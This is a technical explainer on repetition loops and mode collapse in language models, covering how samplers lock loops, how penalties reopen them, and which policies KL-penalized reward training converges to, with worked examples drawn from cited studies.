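# Repetition and mode collapse as attractors when language models are trained on reward

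## What repetition, mode collapse and attractor mean here

Repetition and mode collapse are two ways a language model's output loses variety. In repetition, a single response keeps repeating the same words, while in mode collapse, separate responses to the same request are nearly alike. Both tend to persist once they start, hence the term "attractor", which in the study of dynamical systems means a state that a process returns to after a small push.

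*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of repetition in OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open reasoning model trained to imitate the worked solutions of a larger one, QwQ-32B. The model was given a problem from a high-school mathematics contest. Twelve letters are randomly paired, the letters in each pair are put in alphabetical order to form a word, and the six words are listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model counted the pairings correctly, then repeatedly stated that each word is a sorted pair. It stopped doing that, restated the goal several times, and then began repeating variants of "the word is the same as the pair sorted". It continued this way for the rest of its response, which was limited to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

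Jokes were an early case of mode collapse. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke about a thousand times in early 2023, each time in a new conversation. Of the 1,008 jokes, 909 were identical to one of 25, and the four most common made up about half. Newer models do something similar with stories. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five wordings of "write a story". At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. About half included a lighthouse, and 26.5% included a character called Elias.

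### Choosing the next token

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A sampler then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. The model is a policy, written π, in the sense that it gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so a policy over tokens is also a policy over responses.

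Pure sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Sampling at temperature τ first raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. Greedy decoding, the limit at temperature 0, always picks the most likely token. Truncation sampling removes unlikely tokens before drawing. The common version, top-p, keeps a token only if the total probability of all more likely tokens is below a threshold such as 0.9. Another version, min-p, keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's.

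Entropy measures how spread out the choice is, in units called nats:

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose only four tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The entropy is 0.91 nats. Four equally likely tokens would give ln 4, or 1.39, and a certain token would give 0. A temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.933, 0.043, 0.019 and 0.005, and the entropy falls to 0.30. If we then apply top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, only the first token remains, because its probability already exceeds the threshold, and the entropy falls to zero. The sampling settings caused all of this drop without changing the model's weights.

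Per-token entropy is the average of this quantity over the positions in a response, and "entropy" on its own means per-token entropy here. Sequence entropy is the entropy of the distribution over whole responses.

### Training on reward

Reward training changes the weights. The policy writes responses to a prompt, something scores them, and an optimizer shifts the weights toward what scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the score comes from a second model, fitted to people's preferences between responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) a checker decides whether the answer is right, for instance by running tests on a program. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets out the methods, most of which follow a policy gradient:

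∇J = E[ A · ∇ ln π(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is a sampled response, and A is the advantage, which is the response's score minus the average score expected for that prompt. Training makes the response more probable when A is positive and less probable when A is negative.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) computes each response's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt from the response's own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the right ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update on that prompt. GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can change a sampled token's probability. Once the probability has moved by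 more than a set fraction in the direction the advantage favors, the token's gradient becomes zero.

Two further terms often sit beside the reward:

maximize E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + α · H(π)

The KL penalty, with strength β, penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model from before reward training. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models agree. The entropy bonus, with strength α, rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. Both terms are optional, and Lambert notes that many training recipes for reasoning now switch the KL penalty off entirely.

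### Two processes, each with its own attractors

Generation and training both change a state step by step. In generation, the state is the text so far, and each step adds a token while the weights stay fixed. In training, the state is the policy, and each update changes it.

A generated text only gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state. To describe repetition as an attractor, we therefore count each whole copy of the repeated passage as one step and ask whether another copy follows.

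| | In generation | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | A passage whose likeliest continuation is another copy of itself | A policy for which the average update is zero |
| Stable fixed point | After a stray token, the text goes back to the same passage | After a small change to the weights, later updates lead back to the same policy |
| Attractor | A stable loop, or a set of loops that the text falls back into | A stable policy, or a set of policies that updates lead back to |
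| Absorbing state | Another copy follows with probability exactly one, every time | No batch of samples can produce an update |

An attractor need not be absorbing. OpenThinker3 left two loops before getting stuck in a third, which looks more like several loops pulling the text back than a single trap, though one trace can't settle that. Pipis and colleagues also cut the text off just before the final loop and had both OpenThinker3 and QwQ-32B continue it five times. All of OpenThinker3's continuations looped, and none of QwQ-32B's did. So whether a text is an attractor depends on the model's weights and the sampler.

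The sampler matters most for absorbing states. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call a position in a loop "locked" when the next token of the loop has probability exactly one. They prove that pure sampling never locks a position at any positive temperature, because every token keeps a nonzero probability. Top-p, min-p and greedy decoding can all lock one. In practice the difference can be small, because a response with a tiny chance of escaping a loop may well reach its length limit first.

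The close counterpart in training is a policy that gives one response probability one. It would sample that response every time, so every copy would earn the same reward, every advantage would be zero, and the reward could no longer change the policy. A real policy can only approach this point because its scores are finite. But zero advantage does not require low entropy. A policy that solves every training problem by many different routes also gets equal rewards, so it is a fixed point too if there is no penalty or bonus. The reward corrects any drift in its weights toward wrong answers, but nothing corrects drift that makes one route more common than another. The set of policies that are always right can therefore be an attractor even though no single policy in it is stable.

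The two processes feed each other. Training sets the weights that govern generation, and generation supplies the samples that training scores.

### Four kinds of collapse

A repetition loop occurs within one response, and a model can fall into one even after solving its task. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning often found the answer, presented it, and then got stuck repeating lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." It looped more on easy problems than on hard ones, apparently because it reached an answer more often. Looping also doesn't imply that a policy has lost its variety. Across the models tested, looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, so the models could still produce other continuations.

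Mode collapse is a loss of variety among responses to the same prompt. The lighthouse stories show this loss without looping, since each one moves forward and ends. Mode collapse can also happen while accuracy holds steady. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case from Pandey's study of AI agents in production, where accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of outputs fell 6.5-fold. That figure is second-hand and comes from deployed agents, not a training run.

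Template collapse is a loss of difference between prompts. The term comes from Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, who split the total variety of a model's reasoning in two:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) is the variety of the reasoning Z within a prompt X. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much can be inferred about the prompt from the reasoning. Suppose two prompts are equally common. If a policy draws from the same four templates on both, with equal probability, the variety within each prompt is ln 4 and the mutual information is zero. This is template collapse without mode collapse. If each prompt instead has two equally likely responses of its own, the two terms still sum to ln 4, but each is ln 2. If each prompt has exactly one response, different from the other's, the variety within a prompt is zero, but the response still depends fully on the prompt. This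 is mode collapse without template collapse, and it might be desirable for arithmetic.

Template collapse can also begin before performance drops. In the agents that Wang and colleagues trained, mutual information fell well before task success did.

Accuracy collapse is a sudden fall in task performance during training. Researchers often discuss it alongside a fall in entropy, but it can happen without one. When Wang and colleagues pushed entropy too high, training became unstable and performance collapsed.

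### What the measures catch

The repeated n-gram rate detects verbatim loops by finding runs of n tokens that recur within a response. The result depends heavily on the threshold. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times, and by this definition 30% of OpenThinker3-1.5B's responses loop under greedy decoding. Requiring only 10 appearances of a 10-token run raises the figure to 84%, but when they read the additional responses, nearly all were false alarms, such as a formula repeated for good reason in a solution.

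Strict tests miss loops that change slightly on each pass. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Gemma 4 model that was asked to list the 88 constellations. It got most of the first 47 right, then wrote "Volans" for numbers 48 to 88. The changing numbers break up any long verbatim match, so the paper's detector also compares consecutive lines after stripping the numbers. Against human judgments of 81 outputs, 88% of the loops it flagged were real, and it found 82% of the real loops. The detector is not built to find "doom looping", in which a model uses thousands of tokens to rephrase the same uncertain fact.

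Counting responses cut off at the length limit is no substitute for counting loops, because a response can also hit the limit when it is merely long or has degenerated in some other way. *SEER* (2025), a method for shortening models' reasoning, reports separate counts of loops and cut-offs for its test sets.

The compression ratio of a text is its original size divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repeated text compresses well, so a high ratio can reveal loops, including many with small variations. When a batch of responses is joined together, the ratio also reflects phrases they share. It misses ideas repeated in different words, rises with text length, and is high for tables and code that repeat for good reason. Gzip also misses repeats more than 32 kilobytes apart.

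Falling entropy shows that a policy is narrowing, and entropy takes little computation to record during training. However, it doesn't detect template collapse, as the four-template example shows, and it can count trivial differences as variety. For example, the 1,008 ChatGPT jokes included 348 distinct texts, but only 128 remained after Jentzsch and Kersting removed formatting differences and opening phrases such as "How about this one". They then grouped rewordings of the same pun to get the list of 25. One remedy is to measure content directly. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) does this with a test in which models list words unrelated in meaning, and found that a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average.

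Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled responses solves. It can reveal a loss of useful variety that accuracy does not show. If one policy solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first but never the second, both have an accuracy of 50%. The first policy's expected pass@8 is 99.6%, while the second's is still 50%. But pass@k requires a way to check whether a response is correct, so it does not apply to stories. It also gives ten copies of one proof the same score as ten different proofs.

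The number of samples affects whether a model appears to have lost variety. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) studied about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. Common forms and topics often gave repetitive poems, but sampling at that scale still produced a diverse range. A response with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost never appear in ten samples but is nearly certain to appear in 100,000.

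## Theory: when generated text cannot leave a loop

A process is Markov if the probabilities for its next step depend only on its current state. Text generation is Markov if the state is all the text the model can currently read. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) that a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens give on the order of T^K states. With 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, the number of states has about 4,700 digits. The table of transition probabilities is too large to write out, so theorists either assume that only the last word matters or follow the full model along one path where it keeps repeating itself.

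### Words that many other words lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, assume that each word depends only on the word before it. A model is then a table of transition probabilities, with the end of the text as an absorbing state. The inflow of a word is the sum of its column, meaning the probabilities with which all words lead to it, added up. Here is such a table for a language with three words:

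| From | to A | to B | to C | to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Inflow | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |

A has a high inflow because B and C both usually lead to it. Text at A is back there two steps later with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72. If we even out the table so that each word leads to each of the other two with probability 0.45, every inflow becomes 0.9, and the chance of being back at A after two steps drops from 0.72 to 0.41. The chance of going from A to B and back twice in a row drops from 0.16 to 0.04.

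Fu and colleagues sum chances of this kind over loops of every length k:

R = Σ tr(B^2k) / s^k

B is the table without its last column, and s is the average number of words that can follow a word, which is 2 here. The trace, tr(B^2k), adds up each word's probability of recurring exactly 2k steps later. For each word, this probability is at least the chance of completing two k-step loops in a row. R is 1.16 for the uneven table and 0.91 for the even one. The paper proves an upper bound on R that rises with inflow, and concludes that high-inflow words cause repetition, whether or not they are frequent.

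The proof doesn't establish that conclusion, because a higher upper bound allows more repetition but doesn't guarantee any. Repetition doesn't require high inflow either. If A always leads to B, B to C, and C to A, every inflow is 1 and the text still loops forever.

Greedy decoding produces tables like that one because it gives each word a single fixed successor. With a finite vocabulary, the text must either end or return to an earlier word and repeat the same sequence forever. In the uneven table, the text alternates between A and B forever, although the end has a probability of 0.1 at every step. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.8 allows both B and C after A, but only A after B or C, so the text can switch between two loops but still cannot end.

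*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proved that neural models can have the same problem. If a model's internal activations are bounded, the probability of the end token never falls below some fixed positive value, so pure sampling eventually finishes. Decoding methods that exclude some tokens lose this guarantee because they may exclude the end token at every step. With greedy decoding, 37.9% of a small GPT-2 model's continuations of Wikipedia passages had not ended after 500 tokens.

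To reduce high inflow, Fu and colleagues merged word pairs such as "involved in" into single vocabulary items and retrained. In a language model trained on Wikipedia, merging lowered the share of words that repeated a recent word to 0.18, compared with 0.23 for top-p sampling and 0.59 for greedy decoding. Human raters scored merging and top-p almost the same for repetition (3.40 and 3.38). The paper's sample of improved text still has four consecutive sentences about the same battalion going to Operation Iraqi Freedom.

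Later evidence suggests that inflow does not explain why merging worked. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, got about the same benefit by merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repetitive in the training text, while merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs did nothing. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) was able to compare the tokens where greedy two-token loops end up with equally common tokens in 13 models, and the loop tokens had more inflow in only one. The table still shows how decoding can turn a model that always has some chance of stopping into one that never stops.

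### When truncation removes the exit

Chen and Wang drop the one-word assumption and analyze a loop that has already started. Suppose a phrase has appeared n times. While the text stays in the loop, each position has only one possible context, so a single pass through the model gives the probability q of the loop's next token. The probability that the loop continues for m more copies is the product of the sampler's probabilities for all the loop tokens in those copies.

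The exact conditions for a position to lock, each both necessary and sufficient, are:

- Under top-p with a threshold t above one half, q must be at least t.
- Under min-p, the strongest rival's probability must be below the set fraction of q. With a fraction of 0.1, the loop token has to be more than ten times as likely as the runner-up.
- Under greedy decoding, the loop token only has to be the most likely one.

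One open position keeps a loop from being absorbing. Suppose a three-token phrase has probabilities 0.97, 0.93 and 0.88, and the truncation threshold is 0.9. The first two positions lock. At the third, a runner-up with probability 0.05 survives truncation, and the sampler picks it 0.05/0.93, or 5.4%, of the time. If the third probability then rises to 0.91 and none of the three falls below 0.9 again, the text can't leave the loop.

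Temperature changes the condition only if the software applies it before truncation. The answer then depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the rivals, so for top-p and a temperature τ of at most 1 there are two separate conditions:

sufficient: ln(q / (1 − q)) ≥ τ · ln(t / (1 − t))

necessary: ln(q / q₂) ≥ τ · ln(t / (1 − t))

Here q₂ is the probability of the strongest rival. The two conditions coincide when that rival holds all the remaining probability. At a temperature of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.9, a q of 0.823 is already enough to lock. So lowering the temperature makes it easier for generation to get stuck in a loop.

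Chen and Wang measured how high q gets in practice by giving eleven instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, English and Chinese sentences repeated up to 200 times. They report log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), so a threshold of 0.9 becomes 2.2. The median token was above that after a single copy. Its log-odds climbed steeply over the next few copies, then mostly kept rising slowly, reaching between 6 (Llama-3.2-3B) and 18 (Gemma-2-9B) after 200. At 6, the model gives all other tokens together a chance of one in 400, and at 18, one in 66 million.

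A phrase takes longer to lock than the median suggests, because it locks only when its weakest position does. Half of the sentences had locked at every position after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model. Under top-p 0.9, 71% to 100% of the test phrases stayed locked through the last ten copies measured.

### Loops that fill the limit without locking

Without truncation nothing locks, but that may not help much. If each token has a 0.0001 chance of leaving the loop, the loop survives 3,000 tokens with probability

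0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.74

Such a loop lasts about 10,000 tokens on average. A model with a 3,000-token limit would therefore reach the limit while still in the loop about three times in four, even though it could have left at any point.

Temperature greatly affects this calculation. If there is one rival, with a probability of 0.01 at temperature 1, the loop has practically no chance of lasting 3,000 tokens. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds against the rival, from 99:1 to about 9,800:1, and raises the loop's chance of lasting that long to 0.74.

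Chen and Wang's results are consistent with this account. They asked two models for structured output such as tables and JSON, 360 times each. With the recommended samplers, which truncate, Qwen3-4B looped to the 3,000-token limit 59 times and Llama-3.1-8B 54 times. With truncation off and the temperature still at 0.6, the counts were 53 and 40. At temperature 1, Qwen still looped to the limit 24 times, while Llama never did. So most of the loops that reached the limit didn't need truncation to make leaving them impossible.

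Models also differ widely in how likely they are to leave a loop. After 200 copies of a phrase, the median chance of leaving during the next copy was about one in ten for Llama-3.2-3B and one in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B. If the phrase were 24 tokens long, another 3,000 tokens would fit 125 more copies. If the chances of leaving stayed fixed throughout, Qwen3-8B would still be looping at the end with probability 0.98, and Llama-3.2-3B with a probability of about two in a million.

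*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) shows that, with no length limit, whether a loop without a lock always ends depends on how the gap between the scores of the loop token and its best rival changes as the phrase repeats. If the smallest gap in the phrase grows by a fixed amount with every copy, the chances of leaving shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the loop may last forever at any temperature. If the model's scores settle from copy to copy, so that the gap levels off, the text is certain to leave the loop eventually, but the expected wait grows exponentially as the temperature falls.

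In GPT-2, the median gap rose from 0.36 in the second copy to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. A curve that levels off fit best for 21 of 36 loops. Scores can't grow without limit in a real model anyway, so it is more realistic to expect the text to leave the loop eventually. The temperature at which half of GPT-2's loops would survive fell from 0.67 for one further copy to 0.40 for 1,024 further copies.

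In Farid's tests of four Pythia models, the level at which the gap settled rose with model size, from 3.0 at 70 million parameters to 4.8 at 1 billion. Larger models may still loop less often, because they may enter fewer loops. In Chen and Wang's tests, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 4.5% of its responses, and an older 4-billion-parameter one looped in 15.6%.

### Which penalties reopen the exit

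A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. If it lowers the loop token's score by d before top-p truncation, the conditions become:

sufficient: ln(q / (1 − q)) − d ≥ ln(t / (1 − t))

necessary: ln(q / r) − d ≥ ln(t / (1 − t))

The quantity r is the total probability of the tokens that have not appeared yet, which are not penalized. A penalty with a ceiling therefore only raises the locking point. With top-p 0.9, a penalty of 1 moves it from 0.9 to 0.961, and a penalty of 3 moves it to 0.9945. The probability of the median token in the measured loops eventually exceeded both values. A penalty that keeps growing must eventually let the text leave the loop, provided r doesn't shrink toward zero.

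A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a token's logit for each earlier use of that token. The amount of text it covers can determine whether the penalty has a limit or keeps growing as a phrase repeats. For example, if the penalty is 0.5 per use and covers only the last 64 tokens, that window holds four copies of a 16-token phrase, so a token that occurs once in the phrase loses at most 2. If the penalty covers the whole text, the same token loses 50 after 100 copies.

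| Penalty added to top-p 0.9 | Phrases still locked, range over eleven models |
|---|---|
| None | 71–100% |
| Presence: a fixed 1.0 for any token already used | 19–100% |
| Frequency: 0.5 per use, last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| Multiplicative: factor 1.1, last 64 tokens | 7–99% |
| Frequency, whole text | 0% |
| DRY | 0–2% |
| DRY with a count term | 0% |

The lowest figures for the presence, windowed frequency and multiplicative penalties all come from one model, Gemma-2-2B. In the other ten models, the presence penalty left at least 77% of the phrases locked.

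DRY ("don't repeat yourself"), a sampler popular with people who run models locally, penalizes tokens that would continue copying an earlier passage. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match, but matching restarts at colons, quotation marks, asterisks and line breaks to protect formatting, so a loop of short JSON fields never builds up a long match. When Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every six tokens, 61% of the phrases that had locked under top-p stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% when they inserted one after every eight. Their fix adds a count term, which also penalizes a continuation for the number of times it has already occurred. Over 1,800 structured responses from five models, it cut the number of loops that reached the length limit from 150 to 0.

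Penalties suppress repetition that the task needs as well as loops. DRY lowered accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 points because derivations often reuse expressions. In one case, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. Using the count term without DRY's length rule kept accuracy at the normal level, and one of the 1,800 structured responses still looped to the limit. A frequency penalty over the whole text also left few such loops, but on Llama-3.1-8B it cut the share of requested list items delivered from 66% to 43%.

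Getting out of a loop doesn't restore normal text. Farid raised the temperature whenever GPT-2 started to loop, which reduced the share of responses that looped from 68% to 6%, yet 94% of responses remained repetitive. Changing the sampler doesn't remove the repeated passage from the context.

### What the theory leaves to measurement

The locking conditions require little more of the model than finite scores and no exact ties. But they cover only verbatim loops that have already begun, and the measured curves come from sentences that the researchers repeated themselves. The theory does not cover loops that change their wording. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, 18 school mathematics problems at temperature 0.2. None of its responses looped verbatim, but 13 used up their 1,024 tokens, with the model returning to the same step in slightly different words.

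Pipis and colleagues give a simple Markov example of how a loop begins, which is a separate problem from why text cannot leave one. A solver has to choose among n routes, one of which is right. Its teacher takes the right route with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. A student that can't tell the routes apart gives each one probability 0.7/n. With five routes that is 0.14, less than the 0.3 for going back, so a greedy student returns to the start every time.

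This student's probability of going back is 0.3 on the first visit and 0.3 on the hundredth. A table with fixed entries can't produce the climb that Chen and Wang measured. Fu and colleagues extend their analysis to models whose table changes at each step, but they assume that the changes are independent and average to zero, which rules out a steady rise. The locking theory assumes the rise, so experiments have to identify its cause. Candidates include copying mechanisms inside the model and a small share of looping text in the training data.

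## Theory: which policy reward maximization aims at

Reward training changes the probabilities that a sampler draws from. The policy a run reaches depends partly on the optimizer, but the objective alone determines which policy would score best. For the common objectives, a few lines of algebra give that policy.

### Reward alone

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, begin with an objective that has no penalty or bonus. The policy's score is its average reward:

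J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y)

If one response has the highest reward, moving probability to it from any other response raises the average reward. The best policy therefore always gives that response and has zero sequence entropy. If several responses tie for the highest reward, every way of dividing the probability among them yields the same average reward, including giving all of it to one.

Better rewards or better exploration would not prevent collapse. Suppose the reward measured exactly how much people like each poem, and training tried every possible poem equally often. The optimal model would still always produce the single best poem. Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one. But they argue that a model that keeps a full distribution over outputs can also show how uncertain it is, and that a language model's single most likely output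 is often poor.

### Adding a KL penalty

With a KL penalty the objective becomes:

J(π) = E[ R(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ]

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of the optimum. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives:

J(π) = −β E[ ln π(y) − ln( π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) ) ]

The product π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if it summed to one, so we divide it by its sum, Z:

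π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only best policy.

Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two different right answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 0.5, each right answer's weight grows by a factor of e², and the optimal policy gives the wrong answer with probability 0.17 and the right ones with probabilities 0.62 and 0.21. With β = 0.1, the wrong answer's probability is close to 0 and the right ones have 0.75 and 0.25.

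Korbak and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(R/β) as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. On this reading, the penalty helps define the target, which explains why penalized training can keep the original model's fluency and variety.

But a posterior narrows as the evidence gets stronger, and a smaller β makes the evidence stronger. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the same reward difference count a hundred times as much.

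### How narrow the optimum is

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, measure this by comparing two responses under π*. Z cancels in the ratio, which leaves:

ln( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = ln( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response e^100 times as likely as the other, or about 2.7 × 10^43 (the paper prints 2.6 × 10^43). A gap of 0.0023 is enough for odds of ten to one, and few learned reward models are accurate enough for a gap that small to mean anything.

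*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum. It proves that π* gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it doesn't rule out mode collapse in practice, because a nonzero probability can be as small as one in 10^43, and nobody will ever sample a response that unlikely.

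When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β decides which response comes out ahead. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a peak with reward 0.75 has a log probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and a peak with reward 1 has −5.95. The two are equally likely when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The formula gives these odds at other strengths:

| β | Odds of the reward-1 peak against the reward-0.75 peak |
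|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 4.1 |
| 0.15 | 1 to 1.3 |
| 0.132 | even |
| 0.1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 22 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 billion to 1 |

The trained policy did switch peaks between β = 0.15 and β = 0.1. Both peaks keep a fair share of the probability at moderate β, but a larger β also leaves more probability on low-reward responses.

### Right-or-wrong rewards are a special case

If two responses earn the same reward, the second term of the formula is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. In the example above, the two right answers had a ratio of three to one before training and at both values of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want all good responses to be likely, and no choice of β makes a rare one more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

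As the KL penalty weight β goes to zero, the optimum for right-or-wrong rewards approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong responses removed. Drawing from the reference model and discarding errors would produce samples from it. The filtered model has exactly as much variety among right responses as the reference model.

β also matters less here than it does with graded rewards. If the reference model is right with probability p, the accuracy of the optimum is:

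p · exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/β))

For a reference model that is right 10% of the time, β = 0.23 gives an accuracy of 90% and β = 0.1 gives 99.96%. At lower β, the policy is practically the filtered model, and its KL divergence from the reference model is at most −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats.

Filtering out wrong responses can greatly reduce entropy. Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time, spread evenly over four responses, and wrong 80% of the time, spread evenly over a hundred. Its sequence entropy is 4.46 nats. The filtered model keeps all four right responses, but its entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) makes the same distinction and proposes a penalty that compares the policy with the reference model only on correct responses.

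"Designed to mode collapse" fairly describes training on graded rewards with a small β. With right-or-wrong rewards, the ideal optimum can't explain any loss of variety among the trained policy's right answers relative to the reference model.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse form. It averages over the policy's responses and is large when the policy produces responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The forward form, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses and is large when the policy no longer produces responses that the reference model often produces.

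Textbooks call reverse KL divergence "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering". These labels describe what happens when a simple distribution is fitted to a more complicated one. If you fit a single bell curve to two separate peaks, reverse KL puts it on one peak and forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a distribution flexible enough to have two peaks fits both under either divergence.

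Using the forward form as the penalty also changes the optimum:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, at β = 0.001, Λ is about 1.0005 and the better response gets 99.5%. Odds of 200 to 1 are far less extreme than 10^43 to 1, but most samples would still be the same response. Responses with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO's estimate of the penalty can amount to the forward penalty, so some training runs may have used this form by accident.

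### Changing the reward to change the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works backward from the log-ratio formula. It picks a reward threshold for good responses and finds the good response z that the reference model considers most likely. Every good response y then gets a new reward:

R′(y) = R(z) + β · (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

The extra reward exactly offsets a response's lower reference probability, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the earlier example, with β = 0.001, raising the rarer right answer's reward from 1 to 1.0011 is enough to change the ratio from 3:1 to 1:1.

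In the simplest test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to output 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either. Under ordinary KL-penalized training, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. The ordinary runs collapsed further than the theory predicts. When rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that ended up producing only 2s had moved away from the optimum.

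A harder test trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts with a learned reward model. RLOO, the method MARA was added to, also scores each response against others for the same prompt. A different reward model scored the responses to held-out prompts:

| | Training reward | Held-out reward | Distinct answers in ten | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
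| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The gain in variety is modest. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so even the forward version's lead over GRPO is under two standard errors if the estimates are independent. MARA also didn't recover the semantic diversity that training had removed. In a drug-design task with 10,000 reward evaluations, it found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but they were no more structurally varied.

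Taken literally, MARA's target is also strange for long text. If a checker looks only at the final answer, pages of nonsense followed by the right number count as a good response. There are far more responses like that than sensible solutions, so a policy that made all good responses equally likely would mostly write nonsense. In practice, the policy starts from the reference model and rarely samples such responses, so training rarely reinforces them.

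*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to averaging rewards itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome. The probabilities then become proportional to the rewards, so two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 end up with probabilities of 53% and 47%.

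### The optimum under an entropy bonus

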